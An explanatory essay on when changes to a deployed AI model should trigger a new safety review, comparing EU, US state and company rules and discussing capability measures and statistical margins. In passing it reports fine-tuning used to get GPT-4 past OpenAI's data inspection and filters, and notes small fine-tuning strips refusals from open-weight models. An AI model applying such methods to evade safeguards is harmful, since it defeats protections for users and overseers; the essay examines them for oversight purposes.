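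The examples don't include removing a safeguard, but the general test should cover it wherever the justification relied on that safeguard. The Code's separate rule on frameworks explicitly requires a signatory to reassess its framework early if, among other things, its safety or security measures have become materially less effective and this has materially changed the risk from one of its models.

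The first ground relies on a requirement that every Model Report set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Larkfield might write that its conclusion on cyberattacks assumes sessions of under an hour and no code execution. If the product team later proposes adding code execution, the company has already acknowledged that the old conclusion won't cover it. A developer can weaken this requirement by listing only unlikely conditions, but the AI Office receives the report and can see how short the list is.

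The timing depends on whether the developer meant to make the change. If a deliberate change makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the update and the full risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market. For anything it discovers later, such as an incident or an unexpected ability, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The developer then gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The developer can therefore release a change before the Office has the full update, and doesn't need the Office's approval.

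The Code's glossary doesn't define "materially", though it does define "appropriate" and "state of the art". Between full assessments, signatories run lighter checks at points they choose, based on things like time, training compute, user access or new tools, and they have to justify the choice in their frameworks. These checks can be automated. If a check finds something, the company may have to broaden the assessment or run the full process.

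### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also lets a developer rely on earlier work when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is assessed separately for each systemic risk, and three conditions must be met. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way the harm could happen. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every lightweight benchmark of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to think the risk has increased.

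Under the rule on scores, a developer may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, but it must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. The AI Office text gives no figure for a minor increase or for the margin.

A reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, with no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, which the Code presumes if the developer made the model. The exemption from full assessment for older models is of little use at the frontier, since a new flagship will normally score above anything from early 2025. It helps more with small, cheap models.

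A company that qualifies for every identified risk does not have to file the six-monthly report, and one that qualifies for a given risk does not need the outside evaluation for that risk. These exemptions save substantial work, so developers have a reason to find that two models are alike. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it had skipped.

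The category seems to keep small gains from building up unnoticed over successive versions. A model that took the lighter route hasn't completed the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for its successor. Larkfield would have to keep comparing new versions with the last fully assessed model, and the combined gains would eventually show up in the scores.

### One training run, one model

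The European Commission's guidelines treat all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) The model's lifecycle begins when that run starts and includes all later development by the provider, whether before or after the model goes on sale. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, quotes these guidelines.

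The rule follows from the provider's duty to assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle. Because all versions share one lifecycle, the duty and the earlier evidence carry over to each new version, and the provider can reuse whatever parts of the old assessment still hold. If each fine-tuned version were a separate model, a provider could argue that it had finished with the old one and that the new one should be assessed from scratch.

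Suppose Larkfield sells Lark 2 in January and Lark 2.5 in June, both from the same pre-training run. In Europe, Lark 2.5 is a version of an existing model, so if the change is material, Larkfield must update its report and include a log of what changed. Lark 3, from a new run, is a new model and needs its own report, even if it scores no better than Lark 2.5. In California, Larkfield must use its own framework to determine whether Lark 2.5 is substantially modified. The name and training run are not decisive for a later version.

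The single lifecycle applies to work by the provider or on its behalf. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If it can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines call this criterion indicative, so it is not an absolute cut-off.

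For an original that took 10^26 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^25, or roughly a month's work for the 25,000 chips in the earlier example. Few companies that adapt someone else's model will use anywhere near that much compute, so most will avoid a provider's paperwork. But the amount of compute is a poor measure of the danger a modification adds. A small amount of fine-tuning, far below the threshold, can be enough to remove the refusals from a model whose weights are public. For companies that do cross the threshold, the duties under the Code's transparency chapter cover only the modification.

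### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act has another test for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. These systems need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

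Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning after release can change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. For example, a bank could describe how its credit model will retrain on new data each month, and within what limits. Medical device regulators take a similar approach.

The Code for general-purpose models has no such exemption for planned changes, even though a signatory must describe in its report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The duty to update covers capabilities that "will change materially", so a planned change can trigger it before the change is made. The difference is reasonable because a bank can predict fairly precisely what a monthly retraining will do to a credit score, while a developer that plans three more months of reinforcement learning doesn't know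 which new abilities will result.

### Company policies

Company policies used to set numerical thresholds for a new review. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met that test after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements also triggered an assessment. The second trigger mattered because small improvements can add up even if none comes close to a fourfold rise.

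Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy now centres on periodic Risk Reports, which can cover several models. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Version 3.0 drops the fixed multiple and lets the company judge what "significantly" means.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version provides for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

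OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards reports don't address. One example is a significant change in deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features, that makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable. Another is an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a substantial modification are the same three changes in deployment conditions. The bill has no equivalent of OpenAI's second example, which would cover Larkfield's retrained model.

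Under California's SB 53, only the criterion in a company's legally required framework determines when the company must treat its model as substantially modified. A company can keep that framework separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic did when it published a compliance framework in December 2025, so a trigger in the voluntary policy is not necessarily the legal one.

METR's template shows that a policy can be much more specific. Its imaginary developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or relying on it for significant internal operations. The developer runs a full assessment after any material change in capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances, or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept the risk. METR doesn't present these as its recommendations,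 and it leaves a blank for the developer to justify the trigger points. An auditor could find most of these events in a log, but would have a harder time identifying a "material increase in performance" that way.

### Three changes compared

In the table, Larkfield makes three changes to a model already on sale, one at a time. It gives the model a tool for running code. It applies another round of reinforcement learning that greatly improves the model's hacking ability but changes nothing else about the product. It removes the output filter on biology questions, a filter its safety conclusion relied on. The answers are interpretations of the laws and policies, not rulings by any authority.

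| Test | New tool | Further reinforcement learning | Removal of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, "substantially modified" model | depends on Larkfield's criterion | depends on the criterion; hard to leave out | depends on the criterion; arguably not a change to the model |
| California and New York, modified framework | no | no | only if Larkfield changes the framework too |
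| FRONTIER Act, "substantial modification" | yes, if it requires a risk assessment | unclear | possibly, as a change in deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, "material modification" of the framework | probably not | probably not | probably, as a change in mitigation |
| Illinois SB3444, "material difference" | yes, if foreseen | yes, if foreseen | yes, if foreseen |
| EU Code, updated Model Report | yes, if material | yes | yes |
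| EU Code, still "similarly safe or safer" on the affected risk | probably not | no | no |
| EU one-third guideline, if another company makes the change | no | only above a third of the original compute | no |
| EU high-risk test, if the system is high-risk | yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | same | same |
| Anthropic, 2024 version | only as part of six months' improvements | at a fourfold rise, or as part of six months' improvements | no |
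| Anthropic, version 3.0 | if it makes a new model significantly more capable | same | not before the next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | if it brings meaningful new capabilities | yes | not under the capability trigger |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | yes, if existing reports no longer apply | yes, if the gain is unexpectedly large | yes, if existing reports no longer apply |
| METR's template | light tests before release | light tests, then a full assessment | full assessment |

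The triggers differ most when a company removes the filter. Triggers based on capability don't require a review, because the model's capabilities haven't changed. A company may well have another rule for changes to safeguards, and removing a promised filter would breach its framework in any case. But an enforcer would have to find that breach afterwards, whereas a trigger requires the company to do a review before it removes the filter.

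Larkfield broke a rule in its own framework when it installed a cheaper filter in September without a retest. If the framework had not included that rule, Larkfield might not have broken any Californian rule on changes. The EU Code would have required it to check whether its January conclusion still held with the cheaper filter and, if not, to finish a new assessment before the release.

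## What makes a deployed system more capable, and which measures register it?

A duty to review a system after a material gain in capability works only if someone notices the gain. A developer will know when it has retrained a model, but a deployed system can also improve because an engineer changes a setting, a customer builds better software around the model, or users learn better ways to ask questions.

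### Where the gains come from

| Source of the gain | Do the weights change? | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | yes | yes |
| A better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts | no | yes for its own, seldom for a customer's |
| New tools, such as a browser or a place to run code | only if the developer also trains the model to use them | yes for tools it supplies, otherwise only through traces in its traffic |
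| Longer context, which lets the model work with more text at once | sometimes | yes on its own servers |
| More computation per answer, through longer reasoning or many attempts | no | yes on its own servers, though repeated attempts can look like ordinary use |
| Fine-tuning by customers | yes | partly if they use its service, not if they have downloaded the weights |

Many people can bring about such a gain. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a figure of over 900,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, many of which seem to be modified versions of older models. A developer may not know what a customer's fine-tuning has done, even when it happens on the developer's own servers. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and got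 past both the training-data inspection and the filters.

An old model can also become more capable after a stronger model is released, because the stronger model can write a better scaffold for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds that substantially raised the accuracy of a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. When the weaker model wrote its own scaffold, it achieved only part of that gain. A developer could therefore review a small model thoroughly, change nothing, and find a year later that customers are getting much better results from it.

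### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows most clearly how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new flagship model on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in its series of reasoning tests. The test consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Players score well if they need few moves compared with a human. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the testers' word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with another on the same day.

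| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

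The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings. The gap is 36 points with maximum effort on both harnesses and about 80 points with low effort.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The Standard harness is deliberately plain and works the same way for every company's model. With it, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

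OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both memory features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

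So a change outside the weights can turn a middling score into a nearly perfect one without more computation. On the games both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Astra could probably have played the games well all along, but the plain harness hindered it by making it forget, so the gap doesn't show that the adapter taught it anything. That handicap may be acceptable when comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with the plain harness. But a safety review has to consider the product people can actually use. OpenAI uses both memory features in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so a safety team that tested Astra only on the plain harness would probably have underestimated it.

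It is also unclear how far the result applies to dangerous tasks. ARC Prize points out that its games have a narrow format and fixed, closed-ended rules. Breaking into a network over several hours also requires a model to remember what it has tried. Better memory might therefore raise hacking scores too, but that would need to be measured.

Comparisons between models are misleading if the harness changes at the same time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and describes the test as saturated. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plain harness. With the plain harness for both models, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%. This is still a very large gain, but it excludes the part that comes from better memory.

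A change of harness can raise a system's score, but when the score is already near the top of the scale, the test can hide further gains. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points on the plain harness but less than one point on the adapter, where the score has almost no room to rise. A team that tested the setting only with the adapter might conclude that it made no difference.

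Researchers disagree about how much elaborate scaffolds still help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that in machine-learning engineering, adding hand-designed components such as search trees or separate planners to a plain coding agent helped strong models little and often made results worse. It suggests that developers now train models inside such agents, which moves much of the benefit into the weights.

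*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found limits to this in its experiments. Models trained to do without a scaffold performed worse than the scaffolded original of the same size, although larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The two findings are compatible, and neither conflicts with the ARC result, because keeping a model's memory intact is much more basic than giving it a separate planner. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a more complicated scaffold makes a system more dangerous, but testing only the bare model isn't enough.

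### Five ways to measure a change

Williams and colleagues compiled a table of criteria that regulators could use to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model should have duties. They wanted criteria that track risk, are easy to measure and hard to game, and don't catch too many companies. Most of the criteria could also be used to trigger a new review. Of the five measures below, all but the distance to a dangerous-capability threshold come from their table.

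| Measure | When a developer can apply it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | before the change, from the training plan | almost nothing, since the developer has the records |
| Benchmark gain | after | one set of test runs, from $17,000 to $50,000 each for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | after | test runs plus data on comparable models of several sizes |
| Distance to a dangerous-capability threshold | after, though a forecast is possible before | usually the highest, because it takes experts, realistic tasks and a serious effort to bring out the model's best |
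| Failure of an assumption in the safety case | before, for tools, access and safeguards; after, for what the model can't do | low per change, once someone has written the assumptions down |

A developer measures added training compute by dividing the operations used since the reviewed baseline by the baseline's total. Suppose Larkfield trains its trillion-parameter model on another 170 billion tokens. Training takes approximately 6 operations per parameter per token, so this adds about 10^24 operations, or 1% of an original run of 10^26.

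Training compute does not increase when a developer adds new tools, new scaffolds or longer reasoning, and it barely increases with the small amount of fine-tuning that can strip out a model's refusals. It overstates the importance of a long training run on, for example, customer-service conversations. It can also fall from one flagship model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

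To measure a benchmark gain, the developer runs the same test on the reviewed baseline and the changed system, then subtracts the baseline score from the new one. The difference captures changes from any source, provided that the test covers the ability in question and scores are not already near the maximum. It overstates the improvement if the new version saw the questions in training or if someone built the scaffold around the test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the best scaffolds turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit program steps, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

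Williams and colleagues' table also lists a rise in the cost of running the model as an option. They consider it a good proxy for some risks, since a model that thinks for longer costs more to run. But at every reasoning setting, Astra's better score cost less to achieve, so this measure would have moved in the opposite direction from capability.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Six points on a maths test and six points on a hacking test may be very different achievements. Compute-equivalent gain puts them into a common unit, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to bring the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

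1. Measure the score of a model trained efficiently with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the modification.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an unmodified model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′ / C.

Estimating C′ requires a curve that relates compute to scores across a family of similar models. If scores rise by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of Δ points gives

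CEG = 10^(Δ/b).

Suppose scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and a new scaffold adds 6 points. The scaffold then raises scores as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(6/10), or about 4.

The answer depends heavily on how steeply scores rise with compute. If they rise 5 points per tenfold increase, the same 6 points correspond to a 16-fold increase in compute, and if they rise 15 points, to a 2.5-fold increase. A company that wanted to stay below a fourfold trigger, like the one Anthropic used to have, could choose a test on which scores rise steeply.

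Davidson and colleagues applied the method to results that other researchers had published by 2023. Most of the modifications they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with more than 20 times the compute. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because current models already include many of the same techniques, so adding one again would probably improve performance much less.

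Some of the figures were also hard to believe. The estimated gain from fine-tuning a model on cleaned-up mathematical papers was a factor of 1,700 on one maths test and 5 on two easier ones. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimate for the harder test rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of the values are implausibly high and that the straight-line formula probably doesn't capture how scores grow.

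Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of older models and expresses the gain as an equivalent increase in compute. On a set of hard science questions, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was equivalent to about a ninefold increase. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so a review trigger set at additional compute equal to a third of the original would have missed the improvement.

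Epoch AI treats these numbers as highly uncertain because it had few data points and had to guess which older model each new one was based on. Thinking for longer also accounts for part of the gain, about half for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" threefold yearly gain in effective training compute from improvements made after the main training run. At that rate, these improvements alone would quadruple effective training compute in about 15 months, though the precise figure deserves little weight.

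Compute-equivalent gain is unreliable near the top of a test. Between 98% and 99.9%, the curve of score against compute is almost flat, so a tiny difference in score corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. Epoch AI also notes that very large gains imply training runs that would need more data than exists. The measure tracks capability, so it doesn't register a weaker filter.

### Distance to a dangerous capability

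A large gain on general tests may not change a particular hazard. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, is an extreme case. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions and nothing on many other language tests. Reasoning training helps more widely, but Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked.

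A hazard can also depend on one difficult step. In a hypothetical four-step attack, a model succeeds at three steps 90% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7% of attempts. Improving the three easy steps to 99% raises this to only about 10%, while improving the hard step alone to 50% raises it to 36%. The average score across the four steps would rise by similar amounts, about 7 points in the first case and 10 in the second, even though the attack's success rate rises far more in the second.

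A developer measures the distance to a threshold by first naming a hazard and the level at which the system would need stronger safeguards. It then tests how close the system is to that level, using realistic tasks and the best scaffold it can build. Suppose Larkfield has set its threshold at completing half of a set of network attacks. An update that takes the model from 47% to 51% would require stronger safeguards, while the existing ones may still be enough after a much larger improvement from 10% to 30%.

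Weak testing overstates the distance to a threshold, as the plain ARC harness would have done for Astra. An exam can understate it, because answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. The measure also omits hazards that have no threshold, and it doesn't change when a filter gets weaker or a system's tendency to misbehave gets worse.

Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. The buffer allows for gains that customers or later techniques may add after the tests. Deciding how large to make it is difficult, and companies don't always try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for its treatment of such gains. The framework acknowledged the uncertainty without explaining how large it was or what buffer the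 company had left. It scored 0% on how often the company would test as effective compute rose, because it didn't mention the subject.

### Broken assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument relies on assumptions, which a developer can list, much as the EU Code requires in a Model Report. The developer then checks every proposed change against the list. If a change makes an assumption false or uncertain, the developer reopens the part of the argument that relied on it.

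Williams and colleagues list this criterion in the same table row as benchmark improvements, and say one of its drawbacks is that a regulator can apply it only after the modification. That is true of an assumption that someone has to test, such as "the model can't complete a network attack". But Larkfield knew in April that it was about to add code execution, and in September that it was replacing the filter, so it could have checked both changes against a list before release.

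This is the only one of the five measures that would reliably have caught the cheaper filter. It also gives companies further down the chain a manageable task. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model might meet its duty by staying within the bounds of the original safety case. The developer would need to share at least the part of the safety case that sets out those bounds.

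A list of assumptions can omit important ones because it contains only those somebody thought of. Before the ARC results, a safety team might well not have written down how its test harness handled old reasoning. Very tight assumptions also cause unnecessary work, since an assumption that sessions last no more than 60 minutes fails when one lasts 61.

### Should compute be the trigger?

Compute has the advantage that a developer knows the number in advance and can't easily dispute it. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) call compute thresholds simple and clean, "albeit imprecise", and base the case for them on scaling laws, the observed relationship between training compute and model performance. In *Beyond FLOPs*, an article for the law firm Cravath, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute is an indirect and unreliable measure of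 danger, but they agree that companies need clear lines and think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

Their main objection is that a compute threshold will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. More efficient designs keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. They cite Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold and sell a model that is more error-prone than it needed to be. This worry seems less serious at the frontier, where a company that held back would lose customers to its competitors.

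Pistillo and Villalobos set out four loopholes and propose a correction for each:

| Loophole | Proposed correction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the line | count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Using one model to train another | assume a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
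| Spending compute on answers instead of training | count it, since 100 to 1,000 times more per answer can replace about 100 times as much training |

Under the correction for reuse, a model trained on another model's outputs with 2 × 10^25 operations could be treated as having used 2 × 10^26, which would bring it under the American laws. The fine-tuning loophole was in a federal executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. California and New York already count later training.

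The corrections are sensible for deciding which models a law covers. They help less with changes to a model already covered, because they replace a measurement with an average. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose, and that their list omits scaffolds and methods of choosing between answers. Each correction also makes the rule more complicated, and simplicity was the main reason for having it.

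A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, perhaps very quickly. The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements after the main training run. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year if the fall is threefold. At MIRI's rates it would take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. The higher rates describe companies catching up with abilities others already have, so they are a bigger problem for deciding who is covered than for noticing changes in a leading model.

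The best reply to the critics is probably to treat a large addition of compute as a good reason to retest the system, and a developer can schedule those tests before training starts. If the company has also changed the tools, the scaffold or the filter, a small addition of compute doesn't justify skipping the tests.

Regulators could collect the figures without requiring a review. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register in which developers record the compute used for training, retraining and post-training, report test results, and describe what the model does. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. The paper's summary of the entries doesn't mention scaffolds or reasoning settings, so a register built on it would need an extra field to record a change like the one between Astra's two harnesses.

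## How large must a measured difference be to count as material?

A developer that runs the same test on two versions of a system will almost always get different scores. The developer then has to ask whether the difference would appear again in a repeat test and, if so, whether it matters for risk.

A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared twelve language models' scores in the two languages. Four models had gaps larger than chance would explain, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and *NOLLI* treated scores less than 10 points apart as practically the same. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

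### Deriving the margin from harm

The equivalence margin is the largest difference that a developer will treat as immaterial. Five points is a convenient margin, but a developer can only tell whether it is right by analyzing the harm.

Suppose Larkfield's model completes 52% of the individual steps in network attacks. A gain of 5 points makes it about 10% more likely to complete any one step. But if a real attack takes ten such steps in a row, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing it rises from 0.52^10 to 0.57^10, or from about 0.14% to 0.36%, which is two and a half times as high. If Larkfield judges that its safeguards could cope with at most 50% more successful attacks, its margin for the ten-step attack is about 2 points. For a hazard that takes a single step, the margin would be 26 points.

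Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an old one. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, they consider two margins for how much worse it may be and use the narrower. One typically preserves at least half of the old drug's effect, and the other is the smallest loss that would matter clinically. Narrow margins require huge trials, which gives companies a reason to set wide ones. *Superiority and non-inferiority* suggests asking expert clinicians and patients how large a difference is important. An AI developer has the same reason to choose a wide margin, and the people at risk from a cyberattack usually have no say in that choice.

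The developer also has to fix the margin before it runs the test. Otherwise, a company that has already seen a 6-point gain can easily find reasons to set the margin at 7 points, so that the gain falls below it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives engineers the same advice and favors a margin based on a practical criterion over a round number. Nuclear power has numerical guidance on what counts as a "minimal" increase in risk, but the EU Code and the American frontier laws give no such figure.

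### A six-point gain on 400 tasks

Suppose Larkfield has set a 5-point margin on short hacking exercises. The reviewed baseline attempts 400 of them and solves 52%. The new version attempts another 400, equally hard on average, and solves 58%. The exercises are independent of each other.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the uncertainty in such a difference. The standard error is

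√(0.52 × 0.48 / 400 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gain, so it runs from about −1 to +13 points.

That interval includes both zero and a gain of 12 points, so the new version may be no better than the old one, or it may be 12 points better. The result doesn't support a claim by Larkfield that nothing has changed, or a claim by a critic that the gain exceeds 5 points.

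Researchers often mistakenly report a non-significant difference as no difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) distinguishes "no evidence of a difference" from "evidence of no meaningful difference". A poor test can easily produce the first. If Larkfield had used 40 tasks per version and got the same percentages, the interval would have run from −16 to +28 percentage points. If a rule required a review only after a statistically significant gain, a company could avoid reviews by testing on fewer tasks.

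### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must produce enough evidence to reject the starting assumption that the gain is at least as large as the margin.

In the standard procedure, the analyst runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and concludes that the versions are equivalent only if both succeed. With the usual 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. A capability review needs only the upward test, since a drop in hacking ability isn't a new danger, though an unexplained drop might mean that the capability test is broken. Larkfield's 90% interval runs from about 0 to 12 points, and its upper end is far above the 5-point margin, so Larkfield hasn't shown that the change is immaterial.

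Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible results: different, equivalent, both or undetermined. Larkfield's result is undetermined. Under equivalence testing, that does not show that the old conclusion still applies, though a company might want to treat it as a pass.

The number of tasks depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. Suppose Larkfield accepts a 5% chance of passing a version whose true gain is exactly 5 points. It also wants an 80% chance of passing a version that hasn't changed at all, which statisticians call 80% power. The formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a tool for planning clinical trials, then gives

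n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,240

tasks per version. The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second the variation in each version's results when it succeeds about half the time, and the divisor is the margin squared. With that many tasks, Larkfield passes if the measured gain is below about 1.7 points.

The requirement changes quickly with the assumptions.

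| Change to the calculation | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| none | about 1,240 |
| test in both directions | 1,713 |
| power of 90% instead of 80% | about 1,710 |
| margin of 2.5 points | about 4,950 |
| a true gain of 2 points instead of zero | about 3,430 |
| success near 90% instead of 50% | 457 |
| the same tasks for both versions | about 620 |

When theory doesn't provide a margin, Lakens proposes that psychologists use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a bad rule for safety reviews, because a company that used fewer tasks would get a wider margin. Under Larkfield's error rates, a company could justify a margin of almost 9 points with 400 tasks per version, and almost 18 points with 100. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* more usefully suggests reporting the tightest margin that the data support. Larkfield's first test would support only the claim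 that the gain is under 12 points, which a reader could compare with the margin from the harm analysis.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

The easiest way to improve the test is to give both versions identical tasks. If each version gets a different set, one may happen to get easier questions. Using the same tasks removes that source of error, and only tasks on which the versions' results differ contribute to the measured gain.

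Suppose Larkfield repeats its test on 400 shared tasks. The new version solves 63 that the baseline failed, and fails 39 that the baseline solved. The net gain is 24 tasks, or 6 points as before, but the 95% interval now runs from about +1 to +11. The gain is probably real, though it could be above or below 5 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that testing both models on the same tasks typically halves the variance of the difference between their scores. At that rate, Larkfield needs about 620 shared tasks instead of 1,240 for each version. Averaging several attempts at each task reduces the variance further, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that using shared tasks and averaging attempts together reduce the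 smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

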